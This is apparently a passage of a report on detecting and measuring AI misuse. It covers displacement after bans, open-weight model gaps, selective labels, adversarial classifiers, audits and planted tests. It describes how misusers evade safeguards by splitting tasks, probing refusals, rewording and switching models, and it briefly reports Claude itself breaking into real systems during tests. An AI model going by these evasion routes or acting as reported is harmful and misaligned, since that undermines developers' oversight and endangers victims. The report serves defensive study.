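Displacement means that misuse moves to another model or service after a developer blocks it. It is one of three reasons why detected misuse may fall. Actors may also give up, which is deterrence, or stay on the service and hide better. Suppose a developer detects 100 malicious actors one year and 40 the next:

| | Deterrence | Better concealment | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
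| Malicious actors on the service | 200, then 80 | 200, then 200 | 200, then 80 |
| Detection rate | 50%, then 50% | 50%, then 20% | 50%, then 50% |
| Detected actors | 100, then 40 | 100, then 40 | 100, then 40 |
| Malicious actors using AI anywhere | 200, then 80 | 200, then 200 | 200, then 200 |

Only deterrence reduces the number of people misusing AI, but the developer detects 40 actors in every case.

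The detection rate distinguishes concealment from the other two explanations. If the developer runs a better detector on stored requests from both years and finds many more missed actors in the second year, concealment has probably increased. This works only for content the developer kept and misuse the new detector can recognise. The developer can also measure its detection rate directly with its own test cases.

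When misuse on a service falls, the developer cannot tell from its own data whether the misusers stopped or moved to another model, even if it knows exactly what share of misuse it detects, because the data would look the same in both cases. The most direct evidence comes from outside the service, such as investigators finding that the same groups are still running scams or writing malware with another model.

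A developer can find some hints in its own records by checking what users did after it refused their requests on serious grounds. Suppose it refused 1,000 such users in a month, and 600 never returned to the subject, 350 rephrased the request, and 50 later brought back finished work on the same project. Those 50, who would include the Takaichi user, found help elsewhere or did the work themselves, so the refusals did not deter at least 5% of the group. The 600 could have given up or gone elsewhere, and would include any user who edited everything locally.

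The kinds of misuse that fall also help explain the decline. If users are leaving for open-weight models, misuse should fall mainly in tasks those models do well, whereas a general fear of being caught should also reduce misuse that still requires the best closed models. If detected phishing fell by 60% and detected network intrusion by only 5%, users leaving would be a good explanation, provided the developer had not changed its phishing safeguards at the same time.

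In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, phishing became less common over the year while work inside victims' networks became more common. One reason may be that attackers kept using Claude for difficult work but moved easy work elsewhere. Phishing messages are easy to write with a local model, and OpenAI has found users in China trying to use open-weight models for phishing. Anthropic's study cannot show whether attackers moved this work, because it covers only what they did with Claude.

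Bans can also come too late to stop what an actor has already built. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account ended the consultant's access to Claude for design work but did not cut off the platform's AI. A drop in detected surveillance work after the ban would not indicate how many people the platform was monitoring.

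Blocking can still be useful when it displaces users, because the alternative may be worse at the task. In another case from Anthropic's September report, a researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks using Claude to study bird flu viruses and how they adapt to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of research, so the researcher did all of it with two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and planning. Because the researcher stayed on Anthropic's models, the company could see both the move and how much the weaker models helped. It could not have made that estimate if the researcher had moved to a local model.

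### How long the newest capabilities remain observable

The value of blocking someone from a monitored model depends on how much worse the best unmonitored one is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

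The gap changes with every release. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights became available on 4 November, and had grown by a day each day since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

For cybersecurity the gap is somewhat longer. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. So for roughly half a year after the release of a closed model with a new level of hacking ability, most people who want that ability must use a service where somebody could observe them.

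These are averages over many tasks, and an open-weight model may catch up much sooner on the task an actor cares about. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached the same level earlier with private models, which would give them more time to test a capability themselves. But they cannot learn from public misuse while those models remain private.

Half a year is short compared with the time it takes to learn from deployment. The study of 832 accounts covered a year of bans and appeared three months later. By then, open-weight models had probably caught up with the models the attackers were using at the start of that year. Developers act on individual cases much faster than they publish them. But a developer that waits for a year of data before judging a new cyber capability will reach its judgment after many of the people it is worried about already have an open-weight alternative.

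Illicit distillation could shorten the period further, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new one. Anthropic's research found that training on a leading model's answers can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when few of the answers concern those subjects.

Open-weight models are already capable of serious attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users, when an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people still have. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a criminal did this on a private machine, the first evidence would probably come from the victims.

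How much a developer can learn from detecting little misuse therefore depends on the kind of misuse. The operators in the Takaichi case reported using DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, and writing political comments did not require a newer model. A developer that detects few influence operations in late 2026 has learned little about how many there are. Detecting few attempts to use a hacking ability that appeared last month, and that no open-weight model has yet, is better evidence that such attempts are rare, although the developer still has to allow for misuse on rival services and for actors it failed to catch.

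## Improving safeguards when adversaries adapt to them

AI developers use the misuse they detect to improve their safeguards, much as banks use detected fraud to protect payment cards. Researchers have studied card fraud for longer than AI misuse, and they have found two problems with learning this way. Detected cases are a skewed sample of all cases, and fraudsters change their behaviour once a defence starts to work. AI developers face both problems and have less outside help than banks do.

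### How card companies learn from fraud

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system based on one that a payments company uses every day. Fixed rules first block obviously fraudulent payments. A classifier then compares each authorised payment with the cardholder's habits, such as how much they usually spend, and estimates how likely it is to be fraud. Investigators contact the owners of the most suspicious cards and ask whether they made the payments. If an owner did not, the company blocks the card immediately, and investigators usually check its other recent payments. The company uses the investigators' findings as labels to retrain the classifier, normally at the end of each day.

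Investigators can check only a tiny share of payments. One of the study's two datasets contains more than 54 million online payments from ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day. About 0.2% were fraudulent, which would be some 360 a day, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards.

Other labels come from customers, who complain when they notice a payment they did not make. These labels arrive days or weeks later, partly because some people seldom read their statements. If nobody has complained after a set period, the company treats the payment as genuine. Any fraud that both the classifier and the customer missed therefore enters the training data labeled as genuine.

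The investigators' labels are current but cover only suspicious cards, while the labels that arrive later cover all payments but may reflect tricks that fraudsters have since abandoned. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got more accurate alarms by training a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaging their estimates than by training one classifier on all the labels, because the investigators' few labels have too little influence when mixed with the rest. A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels was good at picking out the day's riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general. An AI developer that trains only on investigated alarms could likewise end up with a classifier whose alarms look accurate but that judges everything else poorly.

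### Why the skew is hard to correct

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If investigators checked half of all large payments but only 1% of small ones, each large payment they checked would count as two and each small one as 100. The weighted sample would then have the same mix of large and small payments as the full set of payments.

When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this method to the investigators' labels, the alarms became less accurate. Investigators are most likely to check the payments that look most like fraud, so the method gave the lowest weights to the examples the classifier most needed. The correction worked when the researchers repeated the test with labels for randomly chosen payments above €500. This sample was still skewed because it left out small payments, but the choice no longer depended on how suspicious a payment looked.

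Reweighting also fails when investigators never check some kind of case, because there are no examples to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses why standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the human experts knew. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with decisions on which experts consistently agree. This could be sensible in medicine, but it would be risky for disguised misuse, because if every reviewer clears the harmless-looking pieces of a split-up project, their agreement shows only that the disguise works on all of them.

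The term selective labels comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The court can't observe this outcome for defendants kept in jail, so nobody can directly check whether an algorithm would have made better decisions.

Their method, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants while a stricter one releases 80%. Researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released and have the algorithm detain the riskiest until only 80% of that judge's defendants remain free. They can then count how many of the people still free missed a hearing, and compare this figure fairly with the stricter judge's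 record. The method cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more than 90% of defendants, because no judge has released that many.

An AI developer could use the idea by assigning alarms to investigators at random. If one investigator fully examines 60% of alarms and the others only 20%, the extra cases would show what the others tend to dismiss. But the developer would learn nothing this way about misuse that never raised an alarm.

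### Retraining on the cases already caught

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a decision system with data collected while that system was in use. The resulting error can be large and can lead a developer to choose the wrong improvement.

A service might have 800 careless malicious actors and 200 skilled ones. If its detector catches 80% of the careless actors and 5% of the skilled ones, the developer has 650 labelled cases, 640 from careless actors and 10 from skilled ones. Skilled actors are 20% of the malicious actors but only 1.5% of the labelled cases.

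The developer retrains the detector on the 650 cases. Almost all of them are careless actors, so the new version gets better at catching careless actors, 95% of whom it now detects, and still catches 5% of the skilled ones. To test it, the developer uses cases with the same mix as its labels:

(640 × 95% + 10 × 5%) / 650 ≈ 94%

The true detection rate is lower:

(800 × 95% + 200 × 5%) / 1,000 = 77%

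Now suppose another team proposes a detector that catches 25% of skilled actors, up from 5%, but is no better at catching careless ones.

| | Original detector | Retrained on labelled cases | Other team's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless actors caught | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Skilled actors caught | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Score on labelled cases | 79% | 94% | 79% |
| True detection rate | 65% | 77% | 69% |

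On the labelled cases, the other team's work looks like a waste of money. It also does worse on the true detection rate, but a clumsy scammer and a capable intruder count equally toward that rate. If a skilled actor does ten times as much damage as a careless one, catching 40 more skilled actors prevents more harm than catching 120 more careless ones. The developer cannot see this advantage in its test because skilled actors make up so little of the sample.

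The example is also optimistic because it assumes that, within each group, the actors the developer caught resemble the ones it missed. The ten skilled actors in the sample probably made mistakes that the other 190 avoided. Reporting a separate score for skilled actors would help, but a score based on ten actors would be very uncertain and probably still too high.

So far in this example, nobody has reacted to the new detector. Suppose 100 of the careless actors get banned, work out why and start behaving like the skilled ones. The true detection rate falls from 77% to 68%, but the test score falls only from 94% to 93%, because the new set of labelled cases contains 665 careless actors and only 15 skilled ones. A developer would probably dismiss a one-point drop in the test score as noise.

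### Training for the adversary's response

Frequent retraining on fresh labels helps when behaviour changes. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from two separate months to create a sudden change in the data. A classifier trained only on the older labels lost 12.5% of its accuracy in choosing cards to check, while one that also used investigators' recent findings lost 7.7%.

A defender who only retrains is always responding to the adversary's previous tactic. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that ordinary methods for handling data that changes allow behaviour to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. They model spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows how the filter works.

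The spam filter gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the total exceeds a limit. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the limit while losing the fewest points in the game. In one version, the spammer loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for a delivered message, so the spammer will add at most 20 words typical of legitimate mail.

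The improved filter works through the spammer's reasoning in reverse. When it receives an innocent-looking message, it considers which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one and adds up their probabilities:

probability of seeing message M from a spammer = sum of the probabilities of all spam messages that the spammer would change into M

A message with a few suspicious words and just enough innocent ones to pass has likely been disguised, so its probability of being spam goes up, even though an honest sender is as likely as before to write such a message.

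Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 after the spammer added words to disguise them. The improved filter missed 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

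These results are impressive, but they come from a simulation in which the spammer behaved exactly as the filter assumed. The filter was given the spammer's exact penalty for each change and gain from each delivered message, and its original training data contained no disguised spam. An AI developer can seldom be sure that its own training data is this clean, because its reviewers may already have labelled disguised requests as harmless.

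In repeated play, the advantage also kept shifting between the spammer and the filter. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer stopped using them. After a while the filter treated the words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. If a developer retires a safeguard because nobody uses the old trick any more, people may start using it again.

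### Committing to a rule first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the order of moves explicit. In a Stackelberg game, named after an economist, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The defender goes first by putting a classifier into service, and the adversary then changes its behaviour to suit. Ordinary training chooses the rule that would have done best on past data. In a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses the rule that will do best after the adversary has responded to it:

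ordinary training: choose the rule with the lowest loss on past behaviour

Stackelberg training: choose the rule with the lowest loss on the behaviour that the rule will provoke

For example, a bank may be choosing whether to block payments above €900 or above €300. Fraudsters have been charging €1,000 at a time and get three payments out of each stolen card before its owner notices. Both limits would have stopped every past fraud, so the bank prefers the €900 limit, which inconveniences fewer honest customers. But once fraudsters learn the limit, they charge just under it. The bank then loses about €2,700 per card with the higher limit and €900 with the lower one. With 100 stolen cards a day, the lower limit saves €180,000 a day. If it also blocks 4,000 more honest payments a day, at a cost of €10 each, the bank is still €140,000 a day better off.

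That conclusion depends on fraudsters making only three payments. If they respond to the lower limit by making nine, they take €2,700 again, and the bank has inconvenienced its customers without reducing its losses. This response is realistic. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro et al., 2018) gives the example of fraudsters who replace one huge payment with smaller, more frequent ones. A defender who trains for the wrong response may therefore do no better than one who ignored the problem.

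Brückner and Scheffer assume that the adversary can see the defender's rule and will respond in whatever way best serves its own interests. The defender doesn't need examples of that response but must know the adversary's goals and costs well enough to calculate it. Worst-case planning instead assumes that the adversary wants to hurt the defender as much as possible, which doesn't describe spammers, who want to sell things and don't care how many errors the filter makes.

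They tested their filters on real email, training them on small samples of old messages and testing them on later ones, in one case over several years. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in six. It also beat the worst-case version 48 to 9, so modeling the adversary's goals realistically was more useful than assuming the worst case. The advantage over standard methods shrank as the filters got more training examples, and it was small on a collection that covered only three months. Real email provides better evidence than a simulated opponent, although the spammers were responding to the filters in use at the time, not to the ones in the experiment.

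AI developers can use the same reasoning without solving the equations, by asking what the adversary would find hard to change. An adversary can easily reword requests, especially with a language model, but would find it much harder to reduce the number of answers needed to copy a model. A safeguard based on particular phrases will therefore stop working sooner than one based on volume or on what the answers make possible. But if the disguised requests are identical to legitimate ones, as in a well-planned decomposition, predicting the adversary's response does not help the developer decide which requests to block.

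### How AI misusers learn from safeguards

An adversary can learn about a safeguard without seeing its code by noting which requests it refuses. Anthropic describes a company that wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, the text Claude produces before its answer. The company first sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then built a larger campaign around the techniques that had worked.

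A high blocking rate during such a test can therefore be misleading, because the later risk depends on whether the attacker found any technique that works. If 12 of 12,000 techniques succeeded, the developer would have blocked 99.9% of the requests. But the attacker would use only those 12 in the later campaign, and the same safeguards might block almost none of it.

A search that involves 12,000 different attempts at the same thing is conspicuous. A developer that notices it can look for the few attempts that succeeded and close the gaps they exposed before the main campaign begins. Someone who tries only 20 techniques, spread over several accounts, gives the developer much less warning.

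Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's older models. The safeguards made the attempts less productive, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had mainly graded the other model's answers, so its part in the project was fairly limited.

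Users who can choose freely between models can get around a safeguard on one model by switching to a less protected one that can still do the job. A developer that tests a new safeguard only on its newest model will therefore overestimate how much misuse it prevents. The developer should include its older models in the test and find out where the blocked users went.

Adversaries can also adapt by changing just a few words. The operator of the Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio staff on their articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the criteria were politically weighted, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, which could have made them targets for security forces, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A classifier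 trained on the operator's first, more open requests might not recognise the later ones.

Some attackers now adapt faster than a defender can retrain. The espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware after each detection until no security product recognised it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers may be able to get past new detections faster than defenders can develop them. A card company that retrains its model overnight on labels, some of them weeks old, would struggle against such an attacker.

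A developer can respond by making a successful attack less useful instead of harder to carry out. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training another model. This gives some protection even when nobody detects the theft.

These examples show that some misusers adapt, but they are a poor guide to how often, because they include only cases in which Anthropic could see both the obstacle and the response.

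### Letting a few suspect payments through

If a card company blocks every payment that its classifier flags as risky, it never learns which of those payments were legitimate. Some companies therefore let a small random share through and wait to see whether the cardholders complain.

Suppose a company would normally block 10,000 payments in a month and lets 100 of them through at random. If customers dispute 60, the company can estimate that 60% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. At an average of €80 each, the 60 frauds cost €4,800. The company can also use the results for training, giving each payment a weight of 100 because each had a 1 in 100 chance of being let through. It could lower the cost by letting through more borderline payments and fewer of the most suspicious ones, and adjusting the weights to match.

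This is worthwhile because the company can limit its losses in advance and repay the victims. An AI developer could perhaps do something similar with spam, by answering a few requests it would normally refuse and watching what the users did next. It could not responsibly do this with requests that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Answering a random sample of blocked biology requests would be reckless even if very few came from dangerous users, and no amount of information about false alarms would justify the risk. Suppose one in 10,000 of these requests comes from someone who could use the answer to cause a catastrophe. If the developer answered 1,000 of them at random, there would be a 9.5% chance that at least one came from such a person.

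The developer probably would not learn the truth anyway. A card company can wait for the cardholder to complain, but the results of a dangerous biology project would appear in a laboratory, perhaps years later, and outsiders might never hear of them. Random audits are safer because the block stays in place while investigators examine a random sample of the users it affected. But these audits take investigators' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect that card investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, since each check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. A developer that wants random audits will therefore have to set aside staff for them.

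### Banning at once or watching first

After a developer confirms misuse, it has to decide whether to ban the account immediately or keep watching it. The same decision is easy for card companies, because blocking a card stops further theft from it, the owner gets a new one, and investigators can still examine the old payments. The criminal may have other stolen cards, but watching this one would let an identifiable customer be robbed.

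A developer that bans an AI account can keep what it has already recorded but loses the account's future activity, which might have revealed the actor's other accounts, customers or purpose. The actor also learns from the ban that something gave them away, and if it comes minutes after a particular request, they can guess that the request triggered it. Banning several accounts together after a delay makes the cause harder to work out, but the accounts stay active in the meantime.

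A rough calculation shows when watching can be worthwhile. Suppose an operation will do 100 units of harm unless the developer shuts down all of it. An immediate ban has a 10% chance of doing that. A week of watching raises the chance to 60%, but the operation does 5 extra units of harm on each of the seven days:

ban now: 90% × 100 = 90

watch for a week: 7 × 5 + 40% × 100 = 75

Watching is better here, but if the daily harm were 10 units, the total would be 110 and the developer should ban at once. The break-even point is about 7 units a day. In practice nobody knows these numbers precisely, and investigators may be tempted to overestimate what another week would teach them.

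Many cyberattacks do too much harm each day for a developer to let them continue while it studies their methods. In one intrusion in Anthropic's September report, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Sometimes no activity is left to monitor by the time misuse is found. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies also used by a set of accounts it had already banned. The evidence from that ban was therefore still useful, even though the ban had not stopped the reselling.

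Influence operations usually leave more time to intervene. Anthropic often sees them while their operators are still planning campaigns and writing material, before any of it reaches the public. Banning the operators at that stage prevents harm, but it also creates a selective label, because Anthropic never learns what the campaign would have done, just as a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether they would have returned to court.

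Low engagement in operations that a developer cut short is weak evidence that such operations are harmless. For example, a French advertising company used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement, and Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the sites could build a real audience. The operation might have failed anyway, or it might have succeeded a few months later, in which case the ban prevented a good deal of harm.

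A developer can sometimes keep learning about an actor after banning it. Anthropic banned the covert platform for life scientists and learned more about it when the operator came back, but only because Anthropic recognised the same people under new identities. A developer that counts on recognising banned users when they return may lose track of them.

Short of banning an account, a developer can restrict it to weaker models, slow it down, or block its most dangerous requests while investigating the rest. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had a similar effect in the bird flu case. Such limits reduce the harm an actor can do while the developer watches, but they may also alert the actor. They work only if the developer knows which kinds of help matter most.

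It can be reasonable to watch low-level fraud or propaganda for a short period with a fixed end date. But the developer should first block attacks on identifiable victims, and work where one more answer from the model could be decisive, and then investigate what it has already recorded.

### Victims who report the crime

Card companies have a major advantage over AI developers because most victims of card fraud can discover it by reading a statement and have a good reason to complain. They complain whether or not the classifier flagged the transaction, so their reports include frauds it missed.

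In the example with 1,000 malicious actors, the original detector missed 160 careless actors and 190 skilled ones. If victims reported a random 30% of these, the developer would learn of 48 more careless actors and 57 more skilled ones. Skilled actors would make up 54% of the reported cases, compared with 1.5% of those the detector found. The developer would see immediately that its detector had a serious weakness, and it would have 57 new examples of skilled misuse to learn from.

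Few victims of AI misuse can provide reports like these. The owner of a stolen key may notice the bill. Someone whose company has been hacked knows about the attack but usually doesn't know which model, if any, the attacker used. Users of the Chinese studio's dating apps who realised that the profiles were fake would probably have complained to the app store or their bank, since they had no reason to contact Anthropic. Anthropic's own records were not much help either, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme.

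Outsiders sometimes report misuse that the developer missed, as investigators did when they tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation. But outside investigators choose their own subjects, so their tips are not a random sample of what the developer missed. In biology, there may be no victim unless the project succeeds.

Card companies treat a payment as genuine when nobody complains, which is a bad practice for AI developers to copy. A cardholder's silence is fairly good evidence that nothing was wrong, but almost nobody complains to an AI developer about misuse, even when it has done real damage. A developer that copied the practice would label nearly everything its detector missed as legitimate use.

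## Measuring what detection misses

A developer cannot learn its true detection rate from the cases it has detected. In the retraining example, a test on such cases gave a rate of 94%, but the true rate was 77%. The developer also needs cases found in other ways. It can sample users at random, plant test cases, search old records using new knowledge, compare the findings of two detectors, or use outside evidence. Skilled actors can evade all of these methods, but not always for the same reason, so the methods are more useful together.

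### Random audits

In a random audit, the developer picks users at random, whether or not they ever triggered an alarm, and reviewers read what those users did. If three of 10,000 audited users turn out to be malicious, the developer can estimate that about 0.03% of all users are.

The difficulty is that serious misuse is rare. If a share p of users is malicious, the chance that n randomly chosen users include no malicious ones is:

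(1 − p)^n

If one user in 100,000 is malicious, an audit has to cover about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten minutes per user, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or a year's work for about 28 people. As an approximation, an audit of n users that finds nothing rules out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. So finding nothing in an audit of 3,000 users is compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, which would be 10,000 malicious users on a service with 10 million.

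Finding what the detector missed is harder still. In the first example in this report, a detector caught 90 of the 100 malicious users among 10 million. A random audit would have to cover about 2.6 million people to have a 95% chance of including even one of the ten users the detector missed.

The developer can save work by auditing more of the users who scored just below the alarm threshold. If six of the ten missed users are among the 100,000 people closest to the threshold, reviewers need to check only about 39,000 of those people for the same chance of finding one. But the other four have low suspicion scores, probably because they hide better, and reviewers cannot find them this way.

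A model can also do the first reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises and groups conversations at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000. If a model read the work of 300,000 users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the legitimate ones, staff would have about 300 false alarms to check along with about three real cases. Staff could manage that many, and they would read far fewer innocent people's conversations.

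Tamkin and colleagues checked Anthropic's classifiers in a similar way. They took a random sample of conversations from the company's consumer service and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 5 for signs of concerning behaviour. They then compared these ratings with the classifiers' flags, topic by topic. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

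The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal misuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed. Human reviewers have the same limitation, because an audit measures only the misuse a reviewer can recognise.

An audit can therefore sample a skilled actor's requests and still miss the misuse. One Iranian actor in Anthropic's September report built malware and fake login pages by dividing the work into ordinary web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of this actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work arrived in small pieces. A reviewer who sampled one of those pieces at random would probably have recorded the user as a legitimate programmer. Reading a user's whole history helps, but this actor used 16 separate organisation accounts. A larger sample does not correct this error, because reviewers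 would misjudge the same kind of request every time.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, authorised testers imitate misuse and the developer counts how many of them its normal process catches. The developer knows about every planted case, so it can calculate the detection rate directly:

detection rate = planted cases caught / all planted cases

Planting cases avoids a weakness in how developers often measure their monitors. Sumers and colleagues measured the recall of Anthropic's summarising monitor against human reviewers' judgements, so misuse that the reviewers also missed could not lower the score. A planted case that the monitor fails to flag counts as a miss even if every reviewer believes it is legitimate.

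The test should cover the whole process, including the investigators, who should not know which accounts belong to testers. The developer should count a project as caught only when somebody confirms it as misuse. Suppose testers run projects of 50 requests each and a monitor flags 5% of requests at random. The monitor will flag at least one request in 92% of the projects, but if investigators read each flagged request without the rest of its project and clear it, the detection rate is zero.

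Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the developer catches 40 of 50 planted cases, the detection rate for such cases could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If it catches none of 20 skilled testers, the rate for testers like these could still be as high as 14%.

Even one planted case can reveal that a safeguard is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms the company used to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A single harmful test request sent through each platform would probably have exposed the problem within days. A detection rate measured on the company's main service would not have applied to this traffic.

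The results hold only for adversaries who behave like the testers. Testers tend to imitate methods the developer already knows about, since those are the ones it can describe to them. They may have a week for a project that a real group would spread over six months, and they cannot lawfully use stolen keys or attack real victims. But testers who work for the developer may know more about its safeguards than any outsider, so the measured detection rate could be lower than the rate for real actors.

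Developers can reduce the first problem by hiring testers with different levels of skill and letting some of them run long projects across many accounts. Developers should report a separate rate for each group, because an average over 80 clumsy tests and 20 skilled ones depends mainly on how many of each they chose to run.

### Searching old records

Developers often learn what to look for after the misuse has happened. In a retrospective search, they apply that knowledge to stored records, for example by running a new classifier on last year's requests or looking for a server address that an investigator has since connected to a criminal group. The search gives a minimum for how much misuse the developer missed.

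Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. A minority had notable potential for misuse, and in those Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. Anthropic counted distinct efforts, which is better than counting accounts when researchers use several. But multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly total, because a year-long project would be counted 12 times.

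A search can also miss incidents by leaving out the records that contain them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude itself had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, but the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed these in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. This search concerned the model's own conduct, but a search for human misuse can fail in the same way.

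After discovering the gap on its feedback platforms, Anthropic had a newer model scan the conversations it had kept. Staff read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk and that did not come from testers, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This is reassuring about crude requests for help with weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about people who split their requests into harmless-looking pieces, since the model would have had little reason to flag those conversations.

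Retrospective searches work best against people who did not expect them. A skilled actor can defeat one by keeping the evidence out of storage, as the covert platform for life scientists did by using zero data retention. Actors can also conceal their affiliation or avoid reusing anything that investigators could later search for.

### Clio and later tools

Most searches start with a known sign of misuse. Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, partly to find misuse that nobody had thought to look for.

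Clio first uses a model to extract a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language. It then groups conversations with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. Finally, it arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad category such as writing and move down to more specific ones.

The ordinary version of Clio discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps those groups and lets a small number of authorised staff trace them back to accounts. In one large group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another group, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt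 to get sexually explicit role-play. Investigators also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure measures how accurately Clio sorts ordinary topics, not how often it detects misuse, and none of the artificial users was trying to avoid being placed in a group.

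Coordinated accounts stand out in Clio because they ask for the same thing many times. If an actor used a few accounts and made a different request from each, Clio would not group those requests together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, including "a single example of extreme misuse", and that it cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Clio could also miss a project spread over several companies' models.

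Later tools cover some of what Clio leaves out. Clio looks for patterns across many users, while the summarising monitor that Sumers and colleagues described two months later examines one user's activity in depth. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot of Anthropic Insights with outside partners, including METR. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about them. This is a better way to estimate how common something is, and it lets outside researchers choose the questions. But the answers can only cover what the researchers thought to ask and what Claude can recognise in a conversation.

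### Capture–recapture

If a developer has two detectors, it can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many actors both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 100 and find that 20 have marks. The second catch contained 20% of the marked fish, so it probably contained about 20% of all the fish, and the lake holds about 500.

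The general formula is:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

Suppose 1,000 malicious actors use a service, 600 of them careless and 400 skilled. The first detector catches 50% of the careless actors and the second catches 40%. Each detector catches 5% of the skilled actors, and within each group, whether one detector catches an actor is independent of whether the other does.

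| | Careless | Skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Caught by first detector | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Caught by second detector | 240 | 20 | 260 |
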